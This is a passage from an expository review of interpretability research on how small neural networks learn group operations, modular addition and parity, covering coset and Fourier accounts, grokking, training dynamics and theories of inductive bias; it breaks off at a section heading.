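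Two opposite ReLUs add up to an absolute value, so the account implies that a network should work at least as well with absolute values instead of ReLUs. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, the average loss fell from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the signs of the contributions from both permutations did no harm, but reversing them for only one permutation reduced accuracy to zero.

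Much of the evidence for the matrix algorithm fits an algorithm based on cosets equally well. In the five-item example, the trace of the 5 × 5 matrix counts the items that the combined permutation and the candidate send to the same place. That count is also the number of these cosets that the two share. Stander and colleagues therefore interpret the match between logits and traces as a by-product of counting shared cosets. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

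### Explanations tested as proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied the same setting in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They accept what both groups found about individual neurons, but object that neither account specifies how the neurons work together. In their account, the standard representation has five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each item. The representation's matrices only rearrange these vectors. The network has a neuron, or several that act as one, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors.

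For inputs *x* and *y*, the neuron for vectors *b* and *b*′ changes the score of candidate *z* by

−*b*ᵀρ(*z*)*b*′ × ReLU(*b*ᵀρ(*x*)*a* − *a*ᵀρ(*y*)*b*′)

where ρ(*x*) is the matrix for *x*, and *a* is here a fixed vector that all 25 neurons share. The factor *b*ᵀρ(*z*)*b*′ is largest when the matrix for *z* turns *b*′ into *b*. If *z* is the right answer, the two terms inside the ReLU are then equal and cancel. The neurons that could lower the right answer's score the most are therefore silent.

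This account combines the earlier two. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they both use a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. The account also explains why Chughtai's networks learned the standard representation more often than another of the same size. The other representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 neurons for the standard one.

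To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For every pair of inputs, it calculates a lower limit on the idealised network's margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. It then uses the weights to calculate how far the real network's logits could deviate from the idealised ones. The real network must be right on every pair where the margin's lower limit exceeds the possible deviation, so the share of such pairs is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

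For one example network, Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 100%, while the coset explanation guaranteed 0%. The coset explanation leaves many details of the weights open, and the program has to use the worst case for them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, and some of their worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The 100% is much stronger evidence, because a wrong explanation could hardly produce it. They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account cannot describe, and the results went in the same direction, so the success with absolute values supports cosets less than it seems to.

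Across 100 networks that differed in their random starting weights, the coset explanation never gave a useful guarantee. The newer explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them but gave no guarantee for about half, so the average guaranteed accuracy was 50.4%. Inspection showed that 45 networks deviated from the newer explanation. In some, the supposedly fixed vector varied between neurons, and in others certain pairs of vectors were missing. The most detailed explanation available therefore fits only about half of the networks, even though they share the same data and design. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every input, and this saving would grow with the size of the group.

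### The Chinese remainder theorem, exact and approximate

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* tries to unify these findings using the Chinese remainder theorem. If a modulus is a product of smaller numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, the theorem lets one compute a sum modulo each smaller number separately and then combine the results.

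We can calculate 8 + 11 modulo 15 from remainders modulo 3 and 5, the prime factors of 15. Divided by 3, both numbers leave a remainder of 2, so their sum leaves 1. Divided by 5, they leave 3 and 1, so their sum leaves 4. The numbers below 15 that leave 1 when divided by 3 are 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and those that leave 4 when divided by 5 are 4, 9 and 14. The only number in both lists is 4, which is the correct answer.

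A cosine wave can pick out a coset by peaking only at its members. Modulo 15, a cosine of frequency 5 can peak at the coset 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and a cosine of frequency 3 can peak at the coset 4, 9 and 14. If a network scores each candidate by adding these two cosines, 4 scores 2 and no other number scores more than 1.31.

A prime modulus has no smaller factors, so no two numbers share a mark. The paper therefore introduces approximate cosets, sets of numbers whose marks lie close together at a given frequency. In the network that adds modulo 113, for example, the numbers 5, 13, 21 and 29 are neighbours on the dial at frequency 14. At that frequency, 21 and 29 scored almost as high as the right answer, 13. At other frequencies, 13 has different neighbours. In the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, a network finds an approximate coset that contains the answer at each of several frequencies,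 then chooses the number that fits best in all of them.

A theorem in the paper estimates how many frequencies this takes. It models each score as a sum of *m* cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δ*m* if

*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where *n* is the modulus and ρ and δ lie between 0 and 1. For a 90% chance of a lead greater than a tenth of *m*, a modulus of 113 needs six frequencies, 1,130 needs eight and 11,300 needs nine. Clocks, pizzas and multilayer perceptrons with learned embeddings followed this pattern, with frequency counts that grew roughly as log *n*.

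Perceptrons with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding are an exception. They use all of the roughly *n*/2 available frequencies, as the 23-number network of He and colleagues did. Adding a layer or a learned embedding sharply reduces how many frequencies the network uses, and the paper doesn't explain why. The paper's claim of universality across all groups is only a conjecture.

### Comparing shapes

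Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues challenged the division into clocks and pizzas in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025). For each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) modulo 59, they treated the pre-ReLU inputs of all the first-layer neurons of one frequency as the coordinates of a point. The resulting 3,481 points form a cloud whose shape shows how the network has combined *a* and *b*.

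Suppose each neuron receives one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*. The researchers prove that if the two waves have the same phase, the cloud is the pizza's flat disc of midpoints. If the phases are independent, the cloud is a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), with one direction corresponding to *a* and the other to *b*. Adding the two sets of coordinates flattens the torus into the disc.

Transformers with fixed attention, transformers with learned attention, and Zhong and colleagues' original "clock" network all produced discs. A perceptron that received the two vectors side by side, rather than added together, produced a torus. Counting the holes in the clouds, over 100 seeds for each design and depth, gave mostly the same result. By the final logits, the networks had generally formed a ring ordered by the sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the designs follow different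 routes from torus to circle, and that the pure clock does not occur naturally.

Their evidence that the first layer of a "clock" contains a pizza-like disc is strong, but the two kinds of transformer are not identical. Their distributions of gradient symmetricity were 0.78 apart on a measure that is close to 0 for identical distributions, compared with 1.35 for the two most different perceptrons. Some neurons in networks with learned attention also carried a wave in *a* + *b*, which requires multiplication. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' earlier finding that two attention heads form such products. Clock and pizza are probably better described as the ends of a range than as two separate kinds of algorithm.

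### One algorithm or several

Whether these networks share an algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. All the networks with simple waves fit the approximate remainder theorem, but that requirement is loose, because the paper proves that any neuron that responds to a single wave activates on an approximate coset. For a cosine with no offset and a modulus of 113, that set contains 57 of the 113 numbers. The shared description is little more than several waves whose peaks coincide at the right answer.

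Two networks may also look unrelated merely because a researcher has described them in unsuitable terms, such as the wrong kind of wave. Earlier researchers analysed modular multiplication with waves suited to addition, and reported that networks use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead uses waves suited to multiplication. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, which a wave in the exponent can represent as a rotation.

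An abstract description is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will use, but predicting its errors takes more detail. One circle in Zhong's fixed-attention network has frequency 17. At that frequency, two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite each other, so the pizza formula gives their sum less than 3% of the maximum score, while the clock formula gives it the full score. An engineer could use the pizza formula to predict that the network would probably get these pairs wrong if the other circles were removed. The approximate remainder theorem would not single them out. In the intact network, the other circles compensate, so no test on the 3,481 pairs would reveal the weakness.

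## How algorithms form during training

To study how an algorithm forms during training, researchers save copies of the network's weights at intervals and examine each one, because the final weights do not show how they developed. These copies, called checkpoints, can show when the network's correct answers begin to depend on a general rule, and whether it memorised its training examples first.

### Grokking

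Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the tables of operations such as modular division and the composition of permutations. In one run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved little for about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues named this late rise grokking.

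The loss on held-out examples rose from about step 100 until step 100,000, then fell. Engineers often stop training when that loss starts to rise, and if they had done so here, they would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. For permutations of five items, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together. On some tables, the network memorised the training examples but did not generalise within the time allowed. This happened for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 even when it trained on 95% of the table.

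Grokking also occurs outside such tables, and even outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and found ways to eliminate it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which only fits a weighted sum of its inputs. A late rise in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has formed an algorithm. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy as three separate events, and warns that the gaps between these events can have different causes even when the curves look similar.

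### Two measures of progress inside the network

Nanda and colleagues knew which algorithm their transformer ended up with, the Fourier method of adding angles, so they could look beyond the training curves and study how it formed inside the network. The transformer's held-out accuracy jumped after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They devised two measures to track the algorithm before the jump.

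Both measures start with the logits for all 12,769 input pairs, written as a sum of waves in *a* and *b*. To compute the restricted loss, the researchers keep only the constant term and the waves in *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies. This loss falls as the remaining terms become able to give the answers by themselves.

The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with only the waves at the key frequencies deleted. A memorised answer applies to one particular pair of inputs, and singling out one pair takes a mixture of many frequencies. Deleting the few key frequencies should therefore barely affect memorised answers but ruin answers that come from the Fourier algorithm. If the excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays low, the network is changing how it produces answers it already gets right.

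The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

On this account, the algorithm forms over 8,000 epochs in which the training and test losses hardly change. Test loss drops only when the network loses its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm on new pairs. The sum of the squared weights falls while the algorithm forms and more sharply while the memorised answers disappear, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases.

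Networks in this experiment did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages complicated solutions). This does not hold for all networks, since Power and colleagues observed grokking in a million-step run without weight decay.

Both measures also require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network, so they could not have computed either measure during the first run. They add that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

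### How a neuron settles on one frequency

The key frequencies vary between training runs. He and colleagues explain how such differences arise in their simpler network, which has no attention and adds numbers modulo 23. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, but after training one frequency dominates.

For each frequency, the neuron has a wave in its input weights, with size α and phase φ, and a wave in its output weights, with size β and phase ψ. The misalignment *D* = 2φ − ψ measures how far a frequency is from the doubled phase of the finished network. As long as all the weights are small, the sizes change at approximately these rates, where *p* is the modulus:

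rate of change of α ≈ 2*p* × αβ × cos *D*

rate of change of β ≈ *p* × α² × cos *D*

Both rates are highest when *D* is zero. Gradient descent also moves *D* towards zero, and does so faster when the waves are larger, so alignment and growth speed each other up.

The equations for one frequency contain nothing about the others, so frequencies compete only by growing at different rates, not by suppressing one another. Suppose two frequencies start at the same size, with α equal to β, but one is perfectly aligned and the other is 90° out of alignment. Solving the equations shows that by the time the first frequency's output wave has grown a hundredfold, the second's has grown less than fourfold. A larger starting size gives a similar advantage. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start at equal size, the one with the smallest misalignment will very probably dominate the neuron.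 They call this a lottery because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

The proof assumes that the neurons square their input, that the network trains on all pairs, and that the starting weights are very small. In experiments, ReLU neurons behaved much the same, except that their input weights also had weak components at three and five times the main frequency. A square wave consists of a main frequency and its odd multiples, so this result fits Swaroop's finding that ReLU networks can learn input weights close to square waves. The theory treats each neuron separately, so it doesn't explain why a whole transformer keeps only five frequencies.

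He and colleagues also held out a quarter of the 529 pairs and added weight decay to study grokking. They describe three stages:

1. Until about step 2,200, the network memorises. All the frequencies in a neuron grow, at different speeds, and the result is a distorted version of the Fourier solution that fits the training pairs.
2. Until about step 10,000, the network continues to reduce its training loss by enlarging its weights, while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron. Test loss drops sharply.
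3. With the training loss almost at zero, weight decay acts nearly alone. The weights shrink and test accuracy creeps towards 100%.

Test accuracy reached about 70% in the first stage, but the network was right only on pairs such as 9 + 5 whose mirror image, 5 + 9, was in the training data. By about step 1,000, it had mastered the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training pairs had fallen to zero. It learned those later.

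These stages do not exactly match Nanda and colleagues' phases. The transformer's weights shrink while the algorithm forms, whereas the smaller network's weights are still growing when the test loss falls. In both accounts, weight decay removes what doesn't belong to the algorithm, but the accounts differ on how much of the algorithm is present when memorisation ends.

### Signs of the algorithm before generalisation

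Swaroop argues that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network has already encoded while memorising. As evidence, replacing the trained weights with ideal waves raised accuracy from 0.40% to 95.8% in the networks trained on faulty data. The replacement keeps only each neuron's main frequency and phases, and uses square waves for the input weights and cosines for the output weights, all of the same height.

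Swaroop also applied the procedure to networks trained on clean data, as soon as they got 99% of their training examples right. At that point the networks got almost no held-out sums right, but their idealised versions got about 85% right.

The memorising networks' weights must therefore contain information that bears on unseen sums. It is less clear that they contain an algorithm, because the rebuilding gives every neuron a single clean frequency and makes all the waves equally strong. These changes are much of what training still has to do after a network memorises. When Swaroop kept the learned heights and offsets of the waves, accuracy from the early checkpoints was only 37% to 63%, depending on the share of wrong answers in training. The rebuilding can also fail on a network that works. Networks with a different activation function (tanh) got 99.6% of held-out sums right, but their idealised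 versions got 0.8%.

Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, show how much a related procedure can add. Their filter keeps only the constant term and the waves in *a* + *b*. They prove that this is the same as replacing each pair's output with the average output over all pairs with the same sum.

For example, five pairs add up to 3 modulo 5:

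| Pair | Table's score for answer 3 | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 (stored) | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3, 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4, 4 (stored) | 1 | 0.4 |

The lookup table stores the answers for two of the pairs and scores every candidate zero on the other three. After filtering, it gives the right answer for all five, because only the correct candidate has a nonzero score. The table still has no rule for addition, but the filter supplies one by grouping the pairs by their sums.

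Janati and colleagues built a lookup table of 3,830 sums modulo 113. It got fewer than 1% of the other 8,939 sums right before filtering and 100% afterwards. With a small adjustment to the stored scores, keeping a single frequency was enough to reach 100%. At step 3,000 of training, one of their real transformers got 0.30% of held-out sums right, but filtering gave 95% accuracy. Since a pure lookup table would pass the same test, this result could be an early sign of the algorithm but doesn't establish it.

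The restricted loss involves a filter of this kind, so its early fall is weak evidence that an algorithm is forming. The excluded loss is better evidence. Deleting the waves in *a* + *b* from the lookup tables left all their training answers correct, whereas deleting only the key frequencies from Nanda and colleagues' transformer increasingly damaged its training answers.

Testing Swaroop's claim requires a control network that has memorised the same true sums but is known to contain no rule, such as one with weights built to store the sums as a table. The only control Swaroop reports is random weights, which gave about 1%. This shows that the procedure can't produce addition from random weights, but not that the network must already contain an algorithm, because traces of memorised sums in the weights may be enough.

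Janati and colleagues offer a further control for filters, which averages only over other held-out pairs. A lookup table has no answers for those pairs. Networks that had already grokked still scored 98% to 100% in this test, so they contained information about sums that were not in their training data. The researchers did not report the test for the checkpoint at step 3,000.

A readout is the final matrix that turns a network's internal activity into logits. New linear readouts were trained on the activity of five networks, using only training examples. They got at most 1.12% of held-out sums right during memorisation and at least 99.4% at healthy checkpoints after grokking. This is some evidence that the networks had no usable algorithm during memorisation, although a linear readout could miss structure present in another form.

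### Accuracy that collapses after grokking

A network can also lose the ability to generalise. Janati and colleagues trained the hidden layers of transformers with Muon, a recent optimiser, and the other parts with AdamW, a more common one. Networks grokked and later lost accuracy with all nine Muon settings they tried. With AdamW alone, networks grokked with seven settings and later lost accuracy with four of those.

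In five runs, the researchers saved the weights just before and just after the update that caused the failure, then combined old and new parts. The old readout still worked well with the updated activity, but the new readout failed even with the old activity. When they fitted fresh readouts to failed checkpoints, again using only training examples, held-out accuracy returned to between 98.2% and 100%. The network therefore still held the information about the sums, but its readout no longer converted that information into answers correctly.

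Rounding errors appear to contribute to this damage. When the training loss is almost zero, standard 32-bit arithmetic computes its gradient inaccurately. The gradients on the 113 logits should sum to zero, but a small error common to all of them remains, and AdamW can turn it into different changes for different answers. The average activity vector had also grown to a length of more than 10,000. Because the readout is multiplied by this vector, a small change in the readout produces a large shift in the logits that is the same for every input.

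The researchers added just this shift to the logits from the old readout. It reproduced each failure almost exactly:

| Run | Old readout | Old readout plus shift | New readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.39% | 32.11% | 31.87% |
| 1 | 94.18% | 9.42% | 9.09% |
| 2 | 100.00% | 0.93% | 0.93% |
| 3 | 91.01% | 53.34% | 53.60% |
| 4 | 98.66% | 66.07% | 66.33% |

Using more accurate arithmetic from step 6,000 onwards prevented the collapse in all five runs up to step 100,000. Correcting only the last update before the failure did not help, so the problem builds up earlier. Rounding is not the only cause, because all four new runs of a design that rescales activity between layers collapsed despite accurate arithmetic. In those runs the damage came from the embeddings, and fresh readouts recovered as little as 2.65%.

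Someone who tested only the final network could miss such a collapse. When the researchers cut the hidden layers' learning rate to a tenth, accuracy still collapsed in all five runs, falling to about the level of guessing in three of them. At step 100,000, all five were back above 99.6%.

### Merging states in the streaming parity task

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied streaming parity, a task that, unlike modular addition, has an unlimited number of possible inputs. A network reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and must output 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. After training on all sequences of up to ten digits, their recurrent network with 100 ReLU units worked on sequences of up to 10,000 digits.

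A finite automaton can do this task. It is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them, and here it needs only two:

```
  start
    |
    v          reads 1
 +--------+ ------------> +--------+
 |  EVEN  |               |  ODD   |
 | output | <------------ | output |
 |   0    |    reads 1    |   1    |
 +--------+               +--------+

 Reading 0 leaves the state unchanged.
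```

On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, it behaves like this:

| Digit read | (start) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Even | Odd | Odd | Even | Odd |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence contains three 1s, so the final output is correct. The machine never needs to know how long the sequence is.

Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from the network by recording its hidden state after every sequence. They counted two sequences as one state of the automaton if they led to the same hidden state, because the network would then treat any further digits identically. At the start of training, when the weights were small and random, the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs. It then expanded into a tree with a separate state for each sequence, which amounts to a lookup table. A complete tree for sequences of up to ten digits has 2,047 states. When the training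 loss reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every new digit led to a state that already existed, and the loss on long sequences dropped at all tested lengths at once.

The training loss depends only on the network's answers for sequences of up to ten digits. Hidden states merge because the network is continuous, meaning that similar hidden states produce similar outputs. The sequences 1 and 1, 0, 0 both contain an odd number of 1s, so they require the same output whatever digits follow. If the network already handles the first correctly and the second has a nearby hidden state, moving the second state towards the first reduces the error. Gradient descent can continue until the two states coincide.

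By van Rossem and Saxe's calculation, two sequences merge only if they require the same output after every continuation in the training data and

*C* < *N* × *G*^(*n* − *m*)

where *N* is the number of continuations in the data, *n* is the length of the shortest continuation and *m* is the length of the shorter sequence. *G*, which is below 1, is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks the distance between two hidden states at each step, and *C* is an unknown constant. More data and smaller starting weights therefore favour merging, and longer sequences should merge first.

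The experiments agree with this in several respects. In each of the 103,460 pairs of sequences that merged, both sequences required the same future outputs. Mergers began only above a certain sequence length, so the final automaton had many more than two states. The extra states were redundant, and a standard simplification procedure reduced the automaton to the two-state machine. This reduction is a better reason to expect correct answers at any length than the test on 10,000 digits.

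The researchers also varied the amount of data and the size of the starting weights. Every network fitted its training set equally well, but accuracy on sequences of 100 digits jumped from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100% once there was enough data and the starting weights were small enough. With too little data or starting weights that are too large, a network keeps its tree and has no rule for longer sequences.

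The theory includes neither weight decay nor noise, so its route from memorisation to a general rule differs from the one Nanda and colleagues describe. The theory also leaves out interactions among more than two states at a time. Similar results on randomly generated automata suggest that parity is not a special case, but the explanation depends on a recurrent network feeding each state back into the same calculation. Transformers have no such loop and do not generalise to every length on parity. In a transformer that learned modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found a similar pattern of splitting and merging in the attention weights but not in the hidden activity.

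## Why training favours some algorithms over others

When a transformer groks modular addition, it first memorises answers that fit the training pairs, then replaces them with the Fourier algorithm. Training must therefore favour that algorithm for some reason other than fitting those pairs. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. Their explanations differ on whether training favours a solution for its smaller weights, larger margin, shorter description or flatter region of the loss.

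### Efficient circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes two opposing pressures on a network that already gets its training examples right. Larger logits lower the loss by making the right answers more confident, but they usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Training should therefore strengthen efficient circuits and weaken inefficient ones.

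A general rule already covers any new training example, so its cost in weights shouldn't grow with the data. A memorising circuit has to store nearly every new example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching a certain level of logits takes a sum of squared weights of 900 for the general rule and 0.6 per example for memorising:

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the general rule |
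|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 900 |
| 1,500 | 900 | 900 |
| 3,000 | 1,800 | 900 |

Above 1,500 examples, the general rule has a smaller weight-decay penalty than memorisation. Stronger weight decay raises both penalties by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 1,500. The theory explains grokking only if we also assume that the general circuit forms more slowly than the memorising one, and Varma and colleagues do not explain why it would.

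The theory also predicts a reverse transition, called ungrokking. If a network has learned the rule from 3,000 examples and then continues training on only 500 of them, memorising becomes more efficient than using the rule. The network should then lose the rule, even though no example contradicts it. Researchers tested this by training transformers on all the sums modulo 113, then continuing on smaller subsets. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other sums dropped sharply to almost zero. This threshold was the same across a range of weight decay strengths.

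In direct measurements of efficiency, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same logits as the dataset grew, while networks that used the Fourier algorithm did not. But the size of the weights varied a lot between random seeds, and the best memorising networks were more efficient than some of the Fourier ones. Near the dataset size at which the two algorithms are equally efficient, a network might end up with a mixture of both. At least 6 of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples did settle at intermediate accuracy, 83% in one case.

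Ungrokking is impressive evidence for the theory because the researchers predicted it before observing it. But the theory relies on weight decay, and some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect.

### The largest margin

Circuit efficiency explains why a rule can beat a lookup table, but not why the rule for modular addition should consist of waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the waves mathematically. A network's margin on an example is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. Enlarging all the weights increases the margin without changing any answer, so a fair comparison has to fix the total size of the weights. Among networks of the same size, the maximum-margin solution is the one whose smallest margin on any training example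 is largest. An existing theorem shows that if the penalty on weights is tiny, the solution with the lowest penalised loss has nearly the maximum margin. The derivation assumes that training finds this lowest-loss solution.

Morwani and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each neuron has one set of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the answers. Let *u*ⱼ, *v*ⱼ and *w*ⱼ be the strengths of frequency *j* in these three sets. If the phases match, the neuron's average contribution to the right answer's lead is proportional to

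*u*₁*v*₁*w*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂*w*₂ + *u*₃*v*₃*w*₃ + …

The sum of the squared strengths is fixed. If a neuron divides it equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product falls to 35% of its former value. The two products add up to 71% of what a single frequency would give. With four frequencies the total is 50%, so it is largest when the neuron uses one. The phases match when the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, which is the doubling that He and colleagues found in trained networks.

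The margin also depends on the closest wrong answer. In the earlier example of 55 + 71 with five equal frequencies, the right answer scored 5 and the closest wrong answer scored 2.59. With all 56 frequencies, the right answer would score 56 and every wrong answer −0.5. This is consistent with the theorem that, in a wide enough network, every maximum-margin solution has single-frequency neurons and uses every frequency. Other solutions also get every sum right, but with smaller margins.

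In experiments modulo 71, networks with squared activations approached the predicted margin, and almost all their neurons had a single frequency. Their training used an unusual penalty, based on the cube of each neuron's weight size. In networks with ReLUs and an ordinary penalty, a typical neuron had about 90% of its power in one frequency.

The theorem doesn't fit the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, which uses only five frequencies. It also assumes training on every possible pair, so the competing solutions give identical answers on all inputs. The theorem therefore explains which mechanism a network uses, but not how the network behaves on new inputs. It also doesn't describe the path that training takes. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes that path for a similar network, which learns one wave after another, but calls a precise explanation of the Fourier features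 an open problem.

### Simple functions and random weights

Another explanation is that more weight settings produce some functions than others, where a function is a complete assignment of outputs to inputs. Suppose someone draws the two weights and *b* of a threshold unit at random between −1 and 1. The unit outputs 0 for every input 27% of the time and works as an AND gate 2% of the time. Both functions fit if the training examples show only that 0, 0 and 0, 1 give 0. Someone who kept drawing until the unit fitted these examples would get the constant function 13 times as often as AND.

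Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this on a larger scale. Their network had seven binary inputs, and thus 128 possible input combinations and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. They expected the probability of a function *f* to obey the limit

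*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

where *K*(*f*) approximates the length of the shortest description of the function, and *a* and *b* depend only on the network. To estimate *K*, they measured how well a standard method compresses the list of 128 outputs. All the frequent functions were highly compressible. If gradient descent chooses almost evenly among the weight settings that fit the data, as the researchers assume, it will usually find a simple function too.

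*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the formula doesn't explain why networks are biased at all, only that any bias should favour simplicity. Even some simple functions are unlikely. According to *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018), random deep networks produce functions whose output stays the same under large changes to the input. Parity has a very short description, but its answer changes whenever a single digit does, so these networks are unlikely to produce it.

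In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias towards simple functions to test whether it causes generalisation. Larger random weights make complex functions more likely in networks with tanh activations, so they used these to weaken the bias. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with the weaker bias did much worse on simple functions than those with the stronger bias, and both kinds did badly on very complex functions.

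Even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. That was not enough to offset the number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. The two effects cancel if each bit also halves a function's probability, but if each bit instead multiplies it by 2^−0.9, functions that are 100 bits more complex are together about 1,000 times as likely as the simpler ones. Mingard and colleagues combined the probabilities from random weights with how well functions of each complexity fit the data. This closely predicted the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, which is good support for the theory in networks of this size.

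*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) comes closer to predicting which of two rules a network will learn. When several features of the input each predicted the answer perfectly, networks relied only on the simplest. Scrambling that feature reduced their performance to about chance, while scrambling the more complex ones did no harm. But the researchers knew which feature was simplest because they had designed the data.

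### Learning as a search for programs

Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026) extends this argument from functions to procedures. Furman hypothesises that deep learning succeeds because it searches, in effect, for short programs that explain the data. A program here is any solution built from simple pieces that each work on only a few inputs. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, a scheme from the 1960s that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight, though no computer can carry it out exactly.

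Like Marr, Furman distinguishes a program from the function it computes. The distinction matters for training because gradient descent can only make small changes to the current weights, so its next step depends on the program those weights encode.

The essay's direct evidence comes from reverse-engineered networks, including the one for modular addition. Furman also cites an experiment in which the same image network generalised from real labels but could only memorise random ones, presumably because real labels have a short explanation that random labels lack. The experiment is weak support for the program hypothesis in particular, since a bias towards simple functions would have the same effect.

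Furman acknowledges two large gaps. Weights vary continuously, and nobody has defined where one program ends and another begins. It is also unclear how gradient descent could find short programs without an impossibly long search. In the discussion below the essay, Furman adds that training doesn't always find the shortest program that fits. A large network could contain a short program that produces random-looking numbers, but gradient descent would break modern cryptography if it could quickly learn that program from examples.

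### Flat regions of the loss

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a way to measure simplicity in the weights themselves. Some of a neural network's weights can often change without affecting its output. For instance, if a neuron never becomes active, its output weights make no difference. Solutions with more of this freedom are called degenerate and occupy flatter regions of the loss.

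The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss decreases. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and its loss is *w*². Making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the range of acceptable weights 10 times narrower, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the range becomes only about three times narrower, and λ is 1/4. A solution with a lower λ is flatter and, in this sense, simpler.

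The theory mostly concerns Bayesian inference, which gives every weight setting a probability based on the data instead of following one path through training. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain, the region around a solution is more probable the lower its value of

*nL* + λ log *n*

where *n* is the number of examples and *L* is the solution's average loss on them. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 20, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution wins, at 1,284 against 1,461. With 100,000 examples it loses, at 11,230 against 10,576. The switch comes at about 31,000. If two rules fit the data equally well, the one with the lower λ wins.

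Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report a 2025 test by Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers received points that followed a linear rule and had to predict the next value. The transformers first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. This is the opposite order to grokking, but it matches the formula if further training acts like additional data. Nobody has proved that assumption, and gradient descent doesn't always find the weights that Bayesian inference makes most probable.

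### Simple for which network?

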